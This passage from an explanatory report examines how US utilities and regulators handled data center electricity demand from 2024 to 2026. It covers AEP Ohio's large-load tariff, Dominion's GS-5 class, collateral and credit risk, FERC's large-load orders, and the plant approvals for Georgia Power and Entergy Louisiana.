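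A national requirement could apply across state lines. On September 15, 2026, the US House passed the Load Forecasting Enhancement Act, a bipartisan bill to make demand forecasts more accurate and transparent. In *Better Load Forecasting Essential to Meeting Data Center Demand, Protecting Ratepayers* (2026), EPSA, the trade association of competitive power generators, welcomed the vote and urged the Senate to act. Its members have a stake in the bill because an inflated forecast strengthens a utility's case for building plants that compete with theirs. The bill will lapse if the Senate does not pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

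## Contracts that make data centers pay for unused capacity, 2024 to 2026

Better forecasts reduce the risk that a utility will build for a data center that never arrives, but someone still has to pay when it happens. In the 1980s, commissions and courts decided who would pay only after utilities had spent the money. Utilities now try to settle this before they build, using large-load tariffs, which set regulated prices and contract terms for very large customers. In *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates*, a study funded by an industry group called the Data Center Coalition, Beer, Chan and colleagues (2026) count at least 38 new such tariffs since 2018, 30 of them from 2025 and 2026. They acknowledge that nobody knows yet how well such protections will work over time.

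### The terms of a large-load tariff

AEP Ohio serves Columbus, where data centers have grown quickly. In March 2023, it stopped signing contracts with new data centers in central Ohio because the power lines into the area had no spare capacity. In July 2025, the state's utility commission adopted a new tariff for data centers that need more than 25 MW (PUCO, 2025), under a settlement among the utility, the commission's staff, the state's consumer advocate and others. The terms below come from AEP Ohio's current tariff book (2026) and its online summary, *Data Center Tariff*.

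| Term | AEP Ohio's version | Loss it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Study fee | $10,000 to $100,000, from a developer that controls its site | Engineering work on casual requests |
| Payment for grid upgrades | Developer repays the local construction costs if it cancels, or delays by more than a year, before opening | Substations and lines for a project that dies early |
| Ramp period | Up to four years, with contracted capacity of at least 50%, 65%, 80% and 90% | Idle equipment while the building fills with computers |
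| Contract length | The ramp plus eight years | Departure soon after the utility builds |
| Minimum bill | Up to 85% of contracted capacity | Use far below what the customer requested |
| Exit fee | Three years of minimum bills, with no exit until five years after the ramp | Early departure by a customer that can pay |
| Collateral | Half of all minimum bills over the contract, unless the customer has strong credit | A customer that can't pay |

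Suppose a data center contracts for 1 GW and draws at most 670 MW, the ratio PG&E found in California. Under the new terms, which set an 85% minimum, it pays for 850 MW. AEP Ohio's older contracts have a 60% minimum, or 600 MW, so it would pay only for the 670 MW it drew. The older minimum therefore matters only when a data center draws much less than normal. Under the new one, developers also pay for ordinary overstatement, which gives them a reason to request what they expect to use. The new minimum is lower for smaller sites, rising from 60% at 25 MW to 85% at about 117 MW.

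If a customer signs and never opens, AEP Ohio can bill it for its full contracted capacity in every month of the contract.

A customer with a four-year ramp can first leave after year nine, when three years of the contract remain. The exit fee is three years of minimum bills, so leaving then saves the customer nothing on those charges. It can save money by finding someone else to take the capacity. AEP Ohio will try to transfer up to 25% of a customer's capacity to another data center, provided that the new customer posts its own collateral and other ratepayers don't end up paying for stranded equipment. POWER Magazine reports that, under the settlement, AEP Ohio will propose ways to return exit fees and any collateral it collects to its retail customers.

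These charges mainly protect investments in power lines. AEP Ohio owns no power plants, so its minimum bill can't protect investment in one. It normally recovers the cost of large regional lines through a transmission charge on all its customers, including data centers. A few developers have agreed to pay for such lines themselves. AEP Ohio (2026) announced in March that the developer SB Energy had committed to pay for $4.2 billion of new transmission for a 10 GW campus in Piketon, Ohio, or $420 million per gigawatt.

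In August 2026, the Ohio commission limited another cost that data centers could shift to other customers. AEP Ohio buys default power at auction for customers who don't choose a supplier. If a large data center suddenly joined this group, the utility might have to buy far more power at a bad time and spread the cost over the whole group. Data centers must now give 180 days' notice before joining, and The Times Leader's *PUCO takes steps to limit data center power cost increase* (2026) reports that AEP Ohio will buy their power separately and charge them the full cost. Their demand can still raise the market price that everyone else pays.

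### What happened to 30 GW of requests

AEP Ohio says the tariff cut a queue of more than 30 GW to 5.6 GW. Other accounts give 13 GW as the remainder, but the figures measure different things. Most of the figures appear in New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts 'right-sized load' as data center pipeline shrinks*, which takes them from a letter the utility sent to the commission in February 2026.

| Amount | What it counts | What the developers had committed |
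|---|---|---|
| 30 GW | Requests in the queue before the tariff | Little or nothing |
| 13.0 GW | Requests for a formal study, at 36 sites | Control of a site and a fee of up to $100,000 |
| 5.6 GW | Contracts signed under the new tariff | Minimum bills of up to 85%, with collateral where required |
| 12.2 GW | Contracts signed before the tariff | Older terms, with a 60% minimum |
| 17.9 GW | All signed contracts | A mix of the two |

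The 13 GW includes the 5.6 GW but not the 12.2 GW. AEP Ohio had therefore promised to serve 17.9 GW of data centers, roughly twice the highest combined demand of all its customers in recent years. More than two-thirds of the 17.9 GW has the weaker protection.

Over half of the queue disappeared when developers had to pay a fee of at most $100,000 and show that they controlled a site. A one-gigawatt AI data center costs about $40 billion, so the fee could hardly have stopped a serious project. Many of the requests that disappeared must have been very speculative, or duplicates of requests elsewhere.

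The drop from 13 to 5.6 GW is harder to interpret, because some developers may have left over the connection dates and would have accepted the minimum bill. In November, AEP Ohio (2025) told the remaining developers by letter that none of their projects could get power before about the end of 2031, and that those later in the central Ohio queue would wait until about 2033. The developers then had 60 days to sign.

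The utility had expected to need two rounds of regional upgrades in central Ohio, the first of which would let it serve about 5.5 GW of the new projects there. Customers signed contracts for only 4.8 GW, so the utility may be able to postpone the second round.

The Ohio Manufacturers' Association thinks AEP Ohio is taking credit for removing demand that was never real. Its president said in The Marietta Times' *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working* (2026) that the utility had quoted 30 GW to the media but never used it for planning, and had not lowered the forecast it gives the grid operator PJM. A planning document from AEP, the utility's parent company, partly supports this. AEP started from about 35 GW of Ohio requests, kept only customers who had land and were ready to sign, and counted 60% of what those customers wanted. Because planners had already discounted these requests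 heavily, the tariff probably changed their forecast much less than the fall from 30 to 5.6 GW suggests, but it did change what developers owe if they don't use the power.

The manufacturers' group has also challenged the tariff in the Ohio Supreme Court, arguing that a utility shouldn't be able to single out one industry. The Buckeye Institute's *Undermining Ohio's Competitive Edge* (2026) warns that the tariff's terms could drive data centers to other states. On the other side, the Office of the Ohio Consumers' Counsel's *Data Centers in Ohio* (2026) argues that an alternative proposed by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta would have put more of the cost on households.

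Strict terms have not kept all large customers away so far. By October 2026, AEP's contracted large loads across all its states had risen 22% to 84 GW (Howland, 2026, *AEP increases investment plan 30% on generation, transmission spending*). Most of the increase came from SB Energy's Ohio project, which is now 10.4 GW. That project is almost twice as large as everything AEP Ohio had signed under the tariff by February, so much of the risk in Ohio now depends on a single developer.

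### Indiana and Virginia

Indiana Michigan Power, another AEP company, and Dominion in Virginia both own power plants, so their contracts have to protect investments in those plants as well as in power lines. Indiana's commission approved Indiana Michigan Power's tariff in February 2025. Dominion won approval that November for a new customer class, GS-5, which takes effect in January 2027, Utility Dive reports.

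| | AEP Ohio | Indiana Michigan Power | Dominion GS-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Customers** | Data centers above 25 MW | Any new load of 70 MW at one site, or 150 MW across several | Data centers and other customers above 25 MW |
| **Contract** | Up to 4 ramp years, plus 8 | Up to 5 ramp years, plus 12 | 14 years |
| **Minimum bill** | Up to 85% of contracted capacity | 80% of contracted capacity | 85% of transmission and distribution demand, 60% of generation demand |
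| **Power plants covered** | No | Yes | Yes |

Dominion's lower minimum for generation makes some sense because a plant that loses its customer can sell power to others, while a substation beside an empty building has few other uses. But a data center that peaks at 67% of its contracted capacity pays nothing extra under a 60% minimum. The generation minimum therefore protects other customers if a data center closes or runs far below normal, but does little about an inflated request.

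GS-5 customers can also give up 20% of their capacity free of charge with three years' notice, or up to 50% if they find a replacement.

In an industry-funded study, Bertolacini and colleagues modeled a 100 MW data center under GS-5. In their main case, the data center pays $836 million in present value over the life of the equipment and costs $799 million to serve, so other customers gain $37 million. Those customers gain $166 million if the power comes from cheaper sources and lose $92 million if it comes from more expensive ones. Other customers can therefore lose money when new power is expensive, even if the contract is strong and the data center runs as planned.

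In the worst case considered, Dominion builds for the data center, it never opens, and other customers lose $57 million, compared with $415 million under Dominion's previous tariff. The $57 million loss would cost a household using 12,000 kWh a year about 50 cents annually. By the same arithmetic, that household would pay about $50 a year if 10 GW of such projects failed together.

Most of this improvement comes from an exit fee equal to 14 years of minimum charges, payable at once. A bankrupt company could not pay that, so Dominion would be left with the collateral, roughly one year's revenue, and the loss would be much closer to the old $415 million.

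### How much a contract leaves unpaid

A customer can meet every term of a 14-year contract and still leave most of a power plant's cost unrecovered. For the $2 billion plant with a 40-year life and an allowed return of 8%, the utility recovers $50 million of the cost each year. After 14 years it has recovered $700 million, and $1.3 billion is outstanding. A 17-year contract, the longest initial term in Indiana, would leave $1.15 billion.

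If the data center stays, or another customer takes its place, nobody loses anything. A utility could remove the risk of a loss by making the data center pay off the plant before its contract ends. The data center would then pay about $243 million a year, about a third more than the average of $184 million under the ordinary formula. Developers would object, with some justification, that they were buying a 40-year plant for the next customer.

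If the data center pays the plant's full cost for five years and then goes bankrupt, the utility still has $1.75 billion to recover. At a discount rate of 8%, that is also the present value of the plant's remaining depreciation and returns. About $1.1 billion of that value comes from the nine years left on the contract and $650 million from later years. Other customers' losses depend on how much of the plant's yearly cost the utility can cover by selling the output to another buyer.

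| Share of yearly cost covered by resale | Loss through year 14 | Loss over the plant's life |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1.1 billion | $1.75 billion |
| 50% | $550 million | $875 million |
| 75% | $275 million | $440 million |

With resale at 50%, the utility would need $550 million of collateral to protect other customers until the contract's original end date, and $875 million to protect them permanently. The bankrupt customer still legally owes its remaining bills, which have a present value of $660 million at a 60% minimum and $935 million at an 85% minimum. But the utility can count only on the collateral, and may wait years for a small share of the rest.

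AEP Ohio's collateral rule gives an idea of how much a utility might hold. The customer posts half of its minimum bills for the whole contract, and each year of on-time payment reduces this by one year's minimum bills. For the plant in the example, with a 60% minimum, the collateral would start at $773 million and fall to $167 million after five years. With an 85% minimum, it would fall from $1.1 billion to $236 million. Both of these five-year amounts are less than half of the $550 million loss.

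In five years the collateral falls by 78%, while the unrecovered cost of the plant falls by only 12.5%. In a 12-year AEP Ohio contract with a full ramp, the collateral would run out during the seventh year, with more than five years left. A company's prospects in this industry can change a good deal in seven years, so a customer that has paid until then may still be a risk. The utility can reassess the collateral requirement if the customer's finances worsen, but by then the customer may have trouble raising the money.

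How much a utility could recover by reselling the power is the most important assumption here and the hardest to estimate. If one data center failed during a shortage like that of 2026, the utility could probably resell the power easily, and other customers might lose nothing. If demand for AI computing collapsed, many data centers would leave at once, and utilities would all be selling spare power into the same weak market. Collateral that is ample for a single failure could then be much too small.

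### Who stands behind the minimum bill

Minimum bills and exit fees protect a utility only if the customer can pay them. Scott Engstrom of GridX, which makes billing software for utilities, told Utility Dive that the risk depends on who has committed to minimum payments of, say, $100 million a year. Engstrom was fairly comfortable that Google, Meta and Amazon could pay over 10 or 15 years. Many other customers have far less money and depend on continued investment in AI.

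AEP Ohio waives collateral only for a company that is rated at least A- by S&P and A3 by Moody's and holds cash worth more than ten times the collateral requirement. For the $2 billion plant with an 85% minimum, the company would need about $11 billion in cash. Few companies besides the largest technology companies can meet such a test.

Even when a hyperscaler is involved, another company may owe the bill. Developers commonly create a separate company for each site, with little property beyond the land and the building. If that company fails, the utility generally has no claim on the parent unless the parent guaranteed the contract. AEP Ohio therefore requires cash, a letter of credit (a bank's promise to pay if the customer doesn't), or a guarantee from a parent or affiliate that meets the same financial test. At a 2% annual fee, a $1.1 billion letter of credit would cost about $22 million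 in its first year, so financially weaker customers pay more for the same power contract.

A data center's owner often rents the building to a cloud company and relies on the rent to pay the utility. The tenant may have no contract with the utility. In February 2025, the investment bank TD Cowen reported that Microsoft had canceled leases for a couple of hundred megawatts of US data centers. Microsoft was not in financial trouble, but the landlords still had to find other tenants, and any power contracts they had signed still applied.

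Neoclouds, younger companies that rent out AI chips, are the weakest tenants. In a November 2025 analysis for the Center for Public Enterprise, Advait Arun found that CoreWeave, one of the largest, owed more than $56 billion in data center lease payments over about ten years. Microsoft and Nvidia together provided over 70% of CoreWeave's revenue, and Arun concluded that its growth might not last if those two failed to meet their commitments. Nvidia also sells CoreWeave its chips, and a slump in demand for AI computing would hurt both companies at once.

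If a neocloud such as CoreWeave fails, a utility will recover little from its chips. CoreWeave has borrowed against its chips, so those lenders would be paid first. The chips would also lose value faster than usual in a slump because their owners would all be trying to sell. Arun thinks neoclouds would do far worse than the big cloud companies in a downturn, and expects some data centers to drop out of their power contracts. Utilities would then cancel the gas plants they had planned for those data centers, but this would limit losses only on plants they had not started building.

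Regulators can make an investor-owned utility's shareholders absorb some of a loss, but a cooperative's only owners are its customers. A manager at the Northern Virginia Electric Cooperative predicted in January 2025 that data centers would account for more than 95% of its energy sales by 2032, and called this both "very concerning" and a great opportunity. Under that forecast, a tenth of its data center sales would be almost twice its sales to everyone else. If it lost those sales, the cooperative would avoid much of the cost of the unneeded power, because it buys electricity on the wholesale market, but it would still have to pay for its substations. In November 2025, Bloomberg reported that Dominion was in talks to buy the cooperative.

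Credit-rating agencies consider how predictable a utility's revenue is. Bertolacini and colleagues cite a guide by the rating agency Fitch that treats cash flow as central to the assessment. Long contracts with reliable data center customers can improve that assessment. But if the new demand is short-lived, the utility still owes what it borrowed to build, and its rating may suffer. Other customers would also pay for any resulting increase in borrowing costs. If a downgrade raised the interest rate by half a percentage point on debt covering half the cost of the $2 billion plant, the extra interest would be $5 million a year.

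The newest contracts have barely been tested. The developers that joined AEP Ohio's first round of studies won't get power before late 2031, and GS-5 starts only in 2027. The lack of a large default under these terms by the end of 2026 is therefore weak evidence that they work.

### Do other customers still pay?

A contract can be well secured and still set the price too low. *Extracting Profits from the Public* (2025), by Eliza Martin and Ari Peskoe of Harvard's Electricity Law Initiative, raises this concern about special contracts, which a utility negotiates with a single large customer. State commissions usually have to approve these contracts, but the price is often secret. Suppose serving a data center costs $210 million a year and the contract brings in $180 million. At the next rate case, the utility can ask to recover the missing $30 million from its other customers. If the price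 is secret, households can't easily challenge the discount. The utility has a reason to offer a discount if it wins a customer that justifies a large new investment.

Martin and Peskoe prefer public tariffs to special contracts because tariffs remove some of the secrecy. A tariff can still set the wrong price, because the commission has to decide how much of the shared grid each group of customers should pay for, and rules written when data centers were small may split the cost wrongly.

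Beer and colleagues reply that the 11 studies they reviewed contain no quantitative evidence that other customers subsidized data centers in the past. One of their firm's studies, for a Virginia legislative commission, found no past or present shift of costs to households. Another, of Amazon data centers in four utility territories, found that each data center paid an average of $3.4 million more than it cost to serve. The review also mentions a working paper that found a small rise in rates after a county's first data center opened.

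Like the rate reductions that Watten and colleagues found, this is reasonable evidence about the past but much weaker evidence about the next 100 GW. Beer and colleagues acknowledge that the risk is real when growth is rapid, that few studies exist, and that most of them rely on correlations in historical data.

A new customer lowers other customers' rates only if it adds more revenue than cost, which is easier when its power use is steady. In an example from Bertolacini and colleagues, power costs an average of $42 per megawatt-hour before the utility adds capacity. The average falls to $36 if the new capacity serves a customer with a 90% load factor, and rises to $45 if the load factor is 25%. A minimum bill helps maintain the revenue but doesn't change the cost of the new plant.

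Borenstein writes in the Energy Institute Blog that the rule that data centers should pay their own way is simple only when a data center sits alone in its own corner of the grid. A utility might build a $100 million substation with room for 1 GW because a data center needs 600 MW. Without the data center, the utility would have built nothing, so it could charge the data center the full $100 million. It could instead charge $60 million for the share the data center uses and hope that a later customer will pay the rest. If no later customer comes, ratepayers owe $40 million. If the data center pays the full amount and a factory connects two years later, the factory gets its capacity free unless it has to reimburse the data center.

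Each of these can reasonably count as a data center paying its own costs. A commission has to choose among them before it knows whether other customers will come, so its choice depends on another forecast.

### The White House pledge and FERC's orders

In March 2026, the White House announced the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, under which data centers are supposed to cover all the costs they impose, without raising other customers' prices or making their service less reliable. Borenstein calls the goal reasonable but could find no details beyond a press release. Because the pledge is so general, state regulators have to decide who should pay the other $40 million for the substation and how much collateral is enough. The chair of Ohio's commission cited the pledge when the commission ordered AEP Ohio to buy data centers' default power separately.

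Federal regulation may have more effect than state regulation because states control only part of the electricity bill. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees charges for the high-voltage grid, and grid operators such as PJM spread some of those costs over many states. If a data center in Ohio fails, AEP Ohio's retail customers may receive its exit fee, while utilities in other states that helped pay for the transmission line serving it may get nothing.

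In October 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright directed FERC to consider standard rules for connecting large loads to the grid. Nearly 200 companies, states and other groups sent comments, according to RMI. On June 18, 2026, FERC issued separate orders to six regional grid operators rather than a national rule. *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* (Sorg and Paullin, 2026) describes the orders as less than the Trump administration wanted, and says in its subtitle that the commission put the operators on a "short leash."

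FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026) finds that PJM's rules appear to be unjust and unreasonable. FERC told PJM and its transmission owners to defend the rules or explain how they would fix them. It wanted a clear process for studying large loads, which it suggested defining as new sites with a peak of at least 50 MW. It also wanted new kinds of service for customers willing to cut their use when the grid is short of capacity, public information on the cost of grid upgrades, and a standard cost recovery agreement.

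That agreement would do for the regional grid what AEP Ohio's repayment terms do for local equipment. The law firm Akin Gump's *FERC Launches Section 206 Proceeding Targeting ISO-NE's Treatment of Large Loads* (2026), which covers the parallel order to New England's grid operator, explains that such an agreement would make large loads bear the costs and risks of the upgrades they need. In the PJM order, FERC also wants these payments to count toward what transmission owners may collect. Otherwise, an owner could recover the cost of the same line twice, once from the data center and again from other customers.

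*FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads* (2026), from the law firm Willkie, notes that the orders give detailed guidance without imposing one national tariff. This lets each region adapt the rules to its own market and may reduce lawsuits, but it also lets developers look for the region with the easiest terms.

All six operators filed their proposals between November 13 and 19, 2026, according to the investment newsletter article *Six Grid Operators Answered FERC on Data Centers. Now Comes the Bill* (Gayed, 2026). *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration*, published in POWER (Patel, 2026), describes the first five as sweeping. PJM wants to study large loads and new power plants in a single one-year review, according to *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (Howland, 2026). Other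 operators concentrated on flexible use, on customers who bring their own power supply, or on making costs more transparent.

FERC normally has 60 days to act on such filings, so decisions could come in January 2027. It has told PJM to disturb existing agreements as little as possible and to allow time to finish those that are nearly complete. Any new federal protection will therefore mostly apply to data centers that have not yet signed a contract.

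## Power plants approved for a few large customers, 2024 to 2026

When a state commission approves a new power plant that a utility will own, it usually commits the utility's customers to that plant for decades. In 2025, regulators in Georgia and Louisiana approved plants meant for a few very large customers. Households served by Georgia Power or Entergy Louisiana can't switch suppliers if the decision turns out badly.

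### Georgia's 10 GW

When Georgia Power filed its long-range plan in January 2022, it expected no significant growth from data centers. In October 2023, well before its next plan was due, it asked for more capacity. By February 2025, it expected its winter peak to grow 58%, from 16.2 GW in 2024–25 to 25.6 GW in 2031–32. The Georgia Public Service Commission's *Order Adopting Stipulation and Granting Certification of Capacity* describes this history and the commission's earlier approval of about 4 GW of capacity.

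On December 19, 2025, the commission approved another 9,885 MW, which was everything Georgia Power had requested and about 60% of its existing winter peak. The order lists each project, and they add up as follows:

| | Georgia Power will own | Georgia Power will buy from others |
|---|---|---|
| Gas plants | 3,692 MW | 2,125 MW |
| Batteries | 3,023 MW | 646 MW |
| Solar with batteries | 350 MW | None |
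| Other | None | 50 MW |
| **Total** | **7,065 MW** | **2,821 MW** |

According to NRDC's *Georgia Commission OKs Largest-Ever Energy Request Dominated by Speculated Data Centers*, expected demand from data centers accounts for about 90% of Georgia Power's request. The law firm Perkins Coie, in *Georgia Public Service Commission Approves Georgia Power’s Major Generation Expansion*, puts the construction cost at $16.5 billion and says customers could pay $50 billion to $60 billion over several decades. Much of the difference is probably the return on the investment.

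### What the commission's staff objected to

The commission's advocacy staff, who argue for the public interest in its cases, recommended in November 2025 that it approve only the capacity that signed contracts could justify (Trokey, Drugan and Pol, 2025, *Direct Testimony and Exhibits*). They analyzed 8,865 MW of the new capacity. Contracts under Georgia Power's new rules, which include minimum bills and exit payments, supported 1,881 MW. Older contracts that let customers leave without penalty supported another 905 MW. The remaining 6,079 MW, nearly 70% of the total, had no supporting contract.

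Staff also compared Georgia Power's forecasts of large customers' demand in 2025 with what those customers were using by the end of July.

| Forecast | Excess over actual demand |
|---|---|
| October 2023 update | 454% |
| January 2025 plan | 126% |
| February 2025 revision | 84% |
| August 2025 revision | 16% |

This is a poor record, but it covers only 11 projects, and some of the data centers were still filling with computers. A Georgia Power witness testified that the company wouldn't have useful data on what share of their requested power customers use until data centers reached full size, several years later. That is a fair objection to staff's evidence, but it applies equally to the company's forecast.

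Staff also noted that 33 of the 135 data center projects in the forecast, totaling 11.3 GW, had dropped out since 2023. Yet Georgia Power gave developers with only an option to buy land a 100% chance of choosing Georgia, the same as developers that owned their sites. It gave developers with no site a 50% chance. Staff would have cut the chance to 50% for developers with only an option and 25% for those with no site.

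Staff worried most that the commission couldn't easily undo its approval. Under Georgia law, the commission can exclude the construction cost of an approved plant from rates only for reasons such as fraud, concealment or imprudence. As Trokey and colleagues understood the law, the commission could penalize Georgia Power for building a plant badly, but not for building one that turned out to be unneeded. This is nearly the reverse of Pennsylvania's "used and useful" rule in the 1980s.

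### The settlement

On December 10, staff dropped their conditions and signed an agreement with Georgia Power to approve the whole request. They told the commissioners that they expected customers to sign the missing contracts within six to 12 months, and that the commission could redirect the company's investments if the customers didn't.

In return, Georgia Power promised to file its next rate case so that revenue from large customers would put "downward pressure" of at least $8.50 a month on a typical household's bill from 2029 through 2031. In *Georgia PSC Commissioners Approve Agreement for New Power Infrastructure* (2025), the commission called this a financial backstop. Its chairman said that data centers "or, if necessary, Georgia Power itself" would pay for the new plants. The five commissioners, all Republicans, approved the agreement unanimously. Tomich (2025) notes in *PSC approves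 huge electricity addition for utility Georgia Power* that the vote came just before Democrats replaced Republicans who had lost their seats in November.

Georgia Power can keep its promise even if bills go up. Two nonprofits, Georgia Interfaith Power & Light and Southface Energy Institute (2025), point out that the company agreed only to file its rate case in a certain way, and that nothing in the agreement fixes the outcome. The commission had ordered similar downward pressure of $2.89 a month for 2026 to 2028. When asked about it, Georgia Power said it had not calculated the benefit to households and that other rising costs had more than offset the revenue from large customers. The promise also covers only three years, compared with 45 for the new gas plants.

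The commission said it would have "ample time" to alter or reverse its approvals if the data centers didn't sign. It can stop an unfinished plant, but customers may then owe much of what Georgia Power has already spent on it. The company will file the rate case in July 2028, and its first new gas units are due in November 2029. Georgia Power will probably have spent most of the money for those units by the time the commission examines the revenue from large customers.

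### How much of the new capacity has customers

Projects can enter Georgia Power's pipeline long before they promise to buy any power. Georgia Power's *Q1 2026 Large Load Economic Development Report* (2026) gives the position at the end of March 2026:

| Stage | Projects | Requested power at full size |
|---|---|---|
| Signed contract | 22 | 9.6 GW |
| Formal request for service | 9 | 2.8 GW |
| Technical review | More than 80 | About 61 GW |

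RMI calculates that demand from the pipeline could exceed 68 GW by 2032, roughly four times Georgia Power's record peak. More than 60 GW of that was still in technical review in May, with no binding commitment. Utility Dive reported that projects totaling 14.3 GW left the pipeline in the third quarter of 2025.

A small part of this pipeline would be enough to use the approved plants. In April, Georgia Power (2026) said that 32 large customers had committed to about 15.6 GW. They will need 10.5 GW if they draw 67% of that at their peak, as PG&E's data centers did, or 7.8 GW if they draw the 50% found in Texas. Georgia Power based much of its case on its February 2025 forecast, which had total demand growing by 9.4 GW. At 67%, the committed customers alone would account for all of that growth. At 50%, they would fall 1.6 GW short, about the output of two of the five gas units the company will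 own. Growth among ordinary customers could fill some of the gap, but some of the data centers won't reach full size until the mid-2030s.

The 61 GW in technical review is more relevant to what Georgia Power builds next. Blackridge Research's *Georgia Power Seeks PSC Approval for Up to 6,000 MW* describes a further request for capacity in 2032 and 2033.

OpenAI accounts for a fifth of the committed power. In July 2026, it announced a $20 billion data center near Savannah, and Georgia Power's *Executed Large Load Contract Filing* (2026) records a signed contract for 3,210 MW. A project of exactly that size was still in technical review at the end of March, so an early-stage project can get a signed contract within months. Kann and Swartz (2026), in *Georgia Power deal to power OpenAI data center is approved*, compare the data center's demand to the output of three reactors at Georgia's Vogtle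 nuclear plant. Democratic commissioners had warned that the deal was risky for households, according to Kann (2026), in *Georgia Power deal to serve $20B OpenAI data center*.

Staff's prediction that customers would sign the missing contracts has partly come true. That July, executives at Georgia Power's parent company said customers had already claimed all the capacity it sought in 2025 "and then some" (Swartz, 2026, *Southern Company's data center pipeline keeps filling up*). But in a statement the next month, Georgia Public Service Commission staff and Georgia Power (2026) still referred to "future" contracts that would be needed to cover the approved plants. The executives may have been counting requests for service as well as signed contracts.

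### Georgia Power's new guarantee

In the same August statement, Georgia Power agreed to raise the $8.50 to at least $15 a month if approved contracts come to cover the plants. It also agreed that if a data center ends its contract early, the company won't ask customers below 100 MW to cover the revenue lost over the rest of the contract's original term.

The second promise covers the years left unpaid when a customer ends its contract early. The new contracts let a customer leave if it gives two years' notice and then pays minimum bills for two more years. A customer that gives notice five years into a 15-year contract would stay through year seven and pay through year nine, leaving six years unpaid. Georgia Power must now cover those six years with money from other large customers, power resales or its shareholders.

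Several risks remain with other customers:

- The guarantee ends with the original contract. After 15 years, two-thirds of the cost of a 45-year plant is still outstanding.
- It covers only data centers that signed under the new rules, while many of the committed customers signed older contracts.
- It measures any shortfall against forecast costs, so it doesn't cover a plant that goes over budget.

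Fuel is a separate risk. A data center pays for the fuel it uses, but its demand can force the utility to run more expensive plants, which raises the average fuel cost for everyone. Staff confirmed at the December hearing that the new contracts don't cover this risk.

Georgia Power's best argument is that large customers share fixed costs that households would otherwise pay alone. The company says growth in these customers helped it freeze base rates for three years. Greene (2026), who runs Georgia Power, argues in *Data centers raise electric prices and lower reliability, but not in Georgia* that households should soon see lower bills. If bills don't fall by 2031, while the promised revenue is supposed to be at its strongest, this argument will look weak. If households do save and the data centers draw at least two-thirds of their contracted power, the staff's first recommendation will look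 too cautious. Even then, it will take until the 2040s to learn whether anyone needs the plants after the first contracts end.

After the November 2026 election, the commission will have its first Democratic majority in 30 years, and the new members plan to challenge the gas plants, according to Canary Media's *New Dem regulators plan to take on Georgia Power’s data center gas*. They will have more freedom to decide on the next request than on plants already under construction.

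### One customer in Louisiana

In August 2025, Louisiana's utility commission allowed Entergy to build three gas plants to serve Hyperion, Meta's data center campus in the state's rural northeast. The plants would have about 2.3 GW of capacity and cost an estimated $3.2 billion. Meta's contract runs for 15 years. If Entergy recovers the cost evenly over a 30-year plant life, $1.6 billion would remain unrecovered when the contract ends. With a 40-year life, $2 billion would remain.

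The plans have since grown. RMI's *Planning for Uncertain Data Center Demand* reports that Entergy intends to build more than 5.2 GW of gas plants for Meta's data centers, along with up to 2.5 GW of solar. At the first three plants' price per gigawatt, 5.2 GW would cost about $7.4 billion, and half of that would still be unpaid after 15 years of a 30-year life.

Meta is a much safer customer than most developers. A campus of this size also brings construction work and tax revenue to a poor part of the state. Entergy could later use the plants to replace older gas units or to serve new factories, and buyers did eventually emerge for power from the early-2000s gas plants.

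But those plants were put to new uses after their first owners had taken the losses, as with the Perryville plant that Entergy bought at half price. This time Entergy will build the plants itself, and its customers could pay full price for surplus capacity. Georgia Power has 32 committed customers, so some can leave while others stay, but Entergy would lose nearly all the demand that justified its plants at once if Meta closed Hyperion or moved its work elsewhere.

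The main concerns are Meta's credit during the 15-year contract and the need for the plants afterward. The approval will look sound if Meta renews well before the contract ends, or if Entergy can retire a similar amount of old capacity. It will look like a mistake if Meta leaves and Entergy has to sell the power for less than the plants' remaining cost.

### Choices between approval and refusal

A commission can approve a utility's request with conditions. The Georgia commission's staff proposed a conditional certificate, which would have let Georgia Power go ahead at its own risk with plants not yet backed by contracts. The company could not have charged customers for a plant until the expected demand arrived, or passed on the cost of any delay caused by a lack of contracts. Georgia Power argued that waiting for signatures "does not signal confidence and commitment" to prospective customers.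 The commission chose the settlement instead.

Regulators can also approve plants in stages. RMI points to Colorado, where regulators combined a first round of bids with a supplemental round and a pool for later needs. The main drawback is delay. Suppose that waiting a year for a contract would add $200 million to the cost of serving a customer who does come, and that building for one who never comes would lose $1 billion. Waiting is then better if the probability p that the customer comes is below about 83%, the range in which (1 − p) × $1 billion is greater than p × $200 million. If the delay would drive the customer away, it would cost more and the case for waiting would be weaker.

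Staging works better with resources that a utility can add in small amounts. RMI modeled a Midwestern utility that builds for data centers, only some of which arrive. If all customers share the cost of the new plants, overbuilding adds $118 a year to an average household's bill when the utility relies mainly on gas, and $94 with more solar and batteries. RMI advocates clean energy and didn't model the cost of building too little, but its result fits the Georgia nonprofits' argument that a 20-year battery matches a 15-year contract better than a 45-year gas plant does. The nonprofits wanted the commission to name McIntosh 12, a 757 MW gas unit due in late 2030, as the first to cancel if demand fell short. One expert witness had called it the most expensive plant of its kind they had seen in the country.

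A commission can also make shareholders guarantee the revenue, as Georgia has partly done. South Carolina instead put the risk of the V.C. Summer reactors on customers. A guarantee works only if it lasts as long as the risk and later commissioners enforce it.

A utility can make a shorter commitment by buying power from someone else's plant. Georgia Power's four purchases from its main round of bidding run for 10 to 20 years, after which the supplier has to find another buyer. Its gas purchases come from existing plants, most of them built during the merchant boom around 2000. Because a utility normally earns nothing on purchased power, the commission lets Georgia Power collect an extra $2.65 a year for each kilowatt it buys under the new contracts. That comes to about $7.5 million a year for all 2.8 GW, less than the $10 million shareholders gained in one year from owning the single $2 billion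 plant in the earlier example.

Finally, a commission can keep old plants open while it waits to see how much demand arrives. In 2025, Georgia's commission postponed the retirement of the coal-burning Scherer 3 unit and of older units at Plant Gaston, keeping about 928 MW available through 2034. The delay avoids a 45-year commitment, and if the data centers don't come, the utility can close the old units with little new investment to recover. But customers pay to maintain aging equipment, and people nearby breathe the pollution for longer. If the data centers come, Georgia Power will still have to replace the old units in the mid-2030s, possibly when many other utilities are trying to buy the same equipment.

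## Paying in advance for forecast demand in the PJM market, 2024 to 2026

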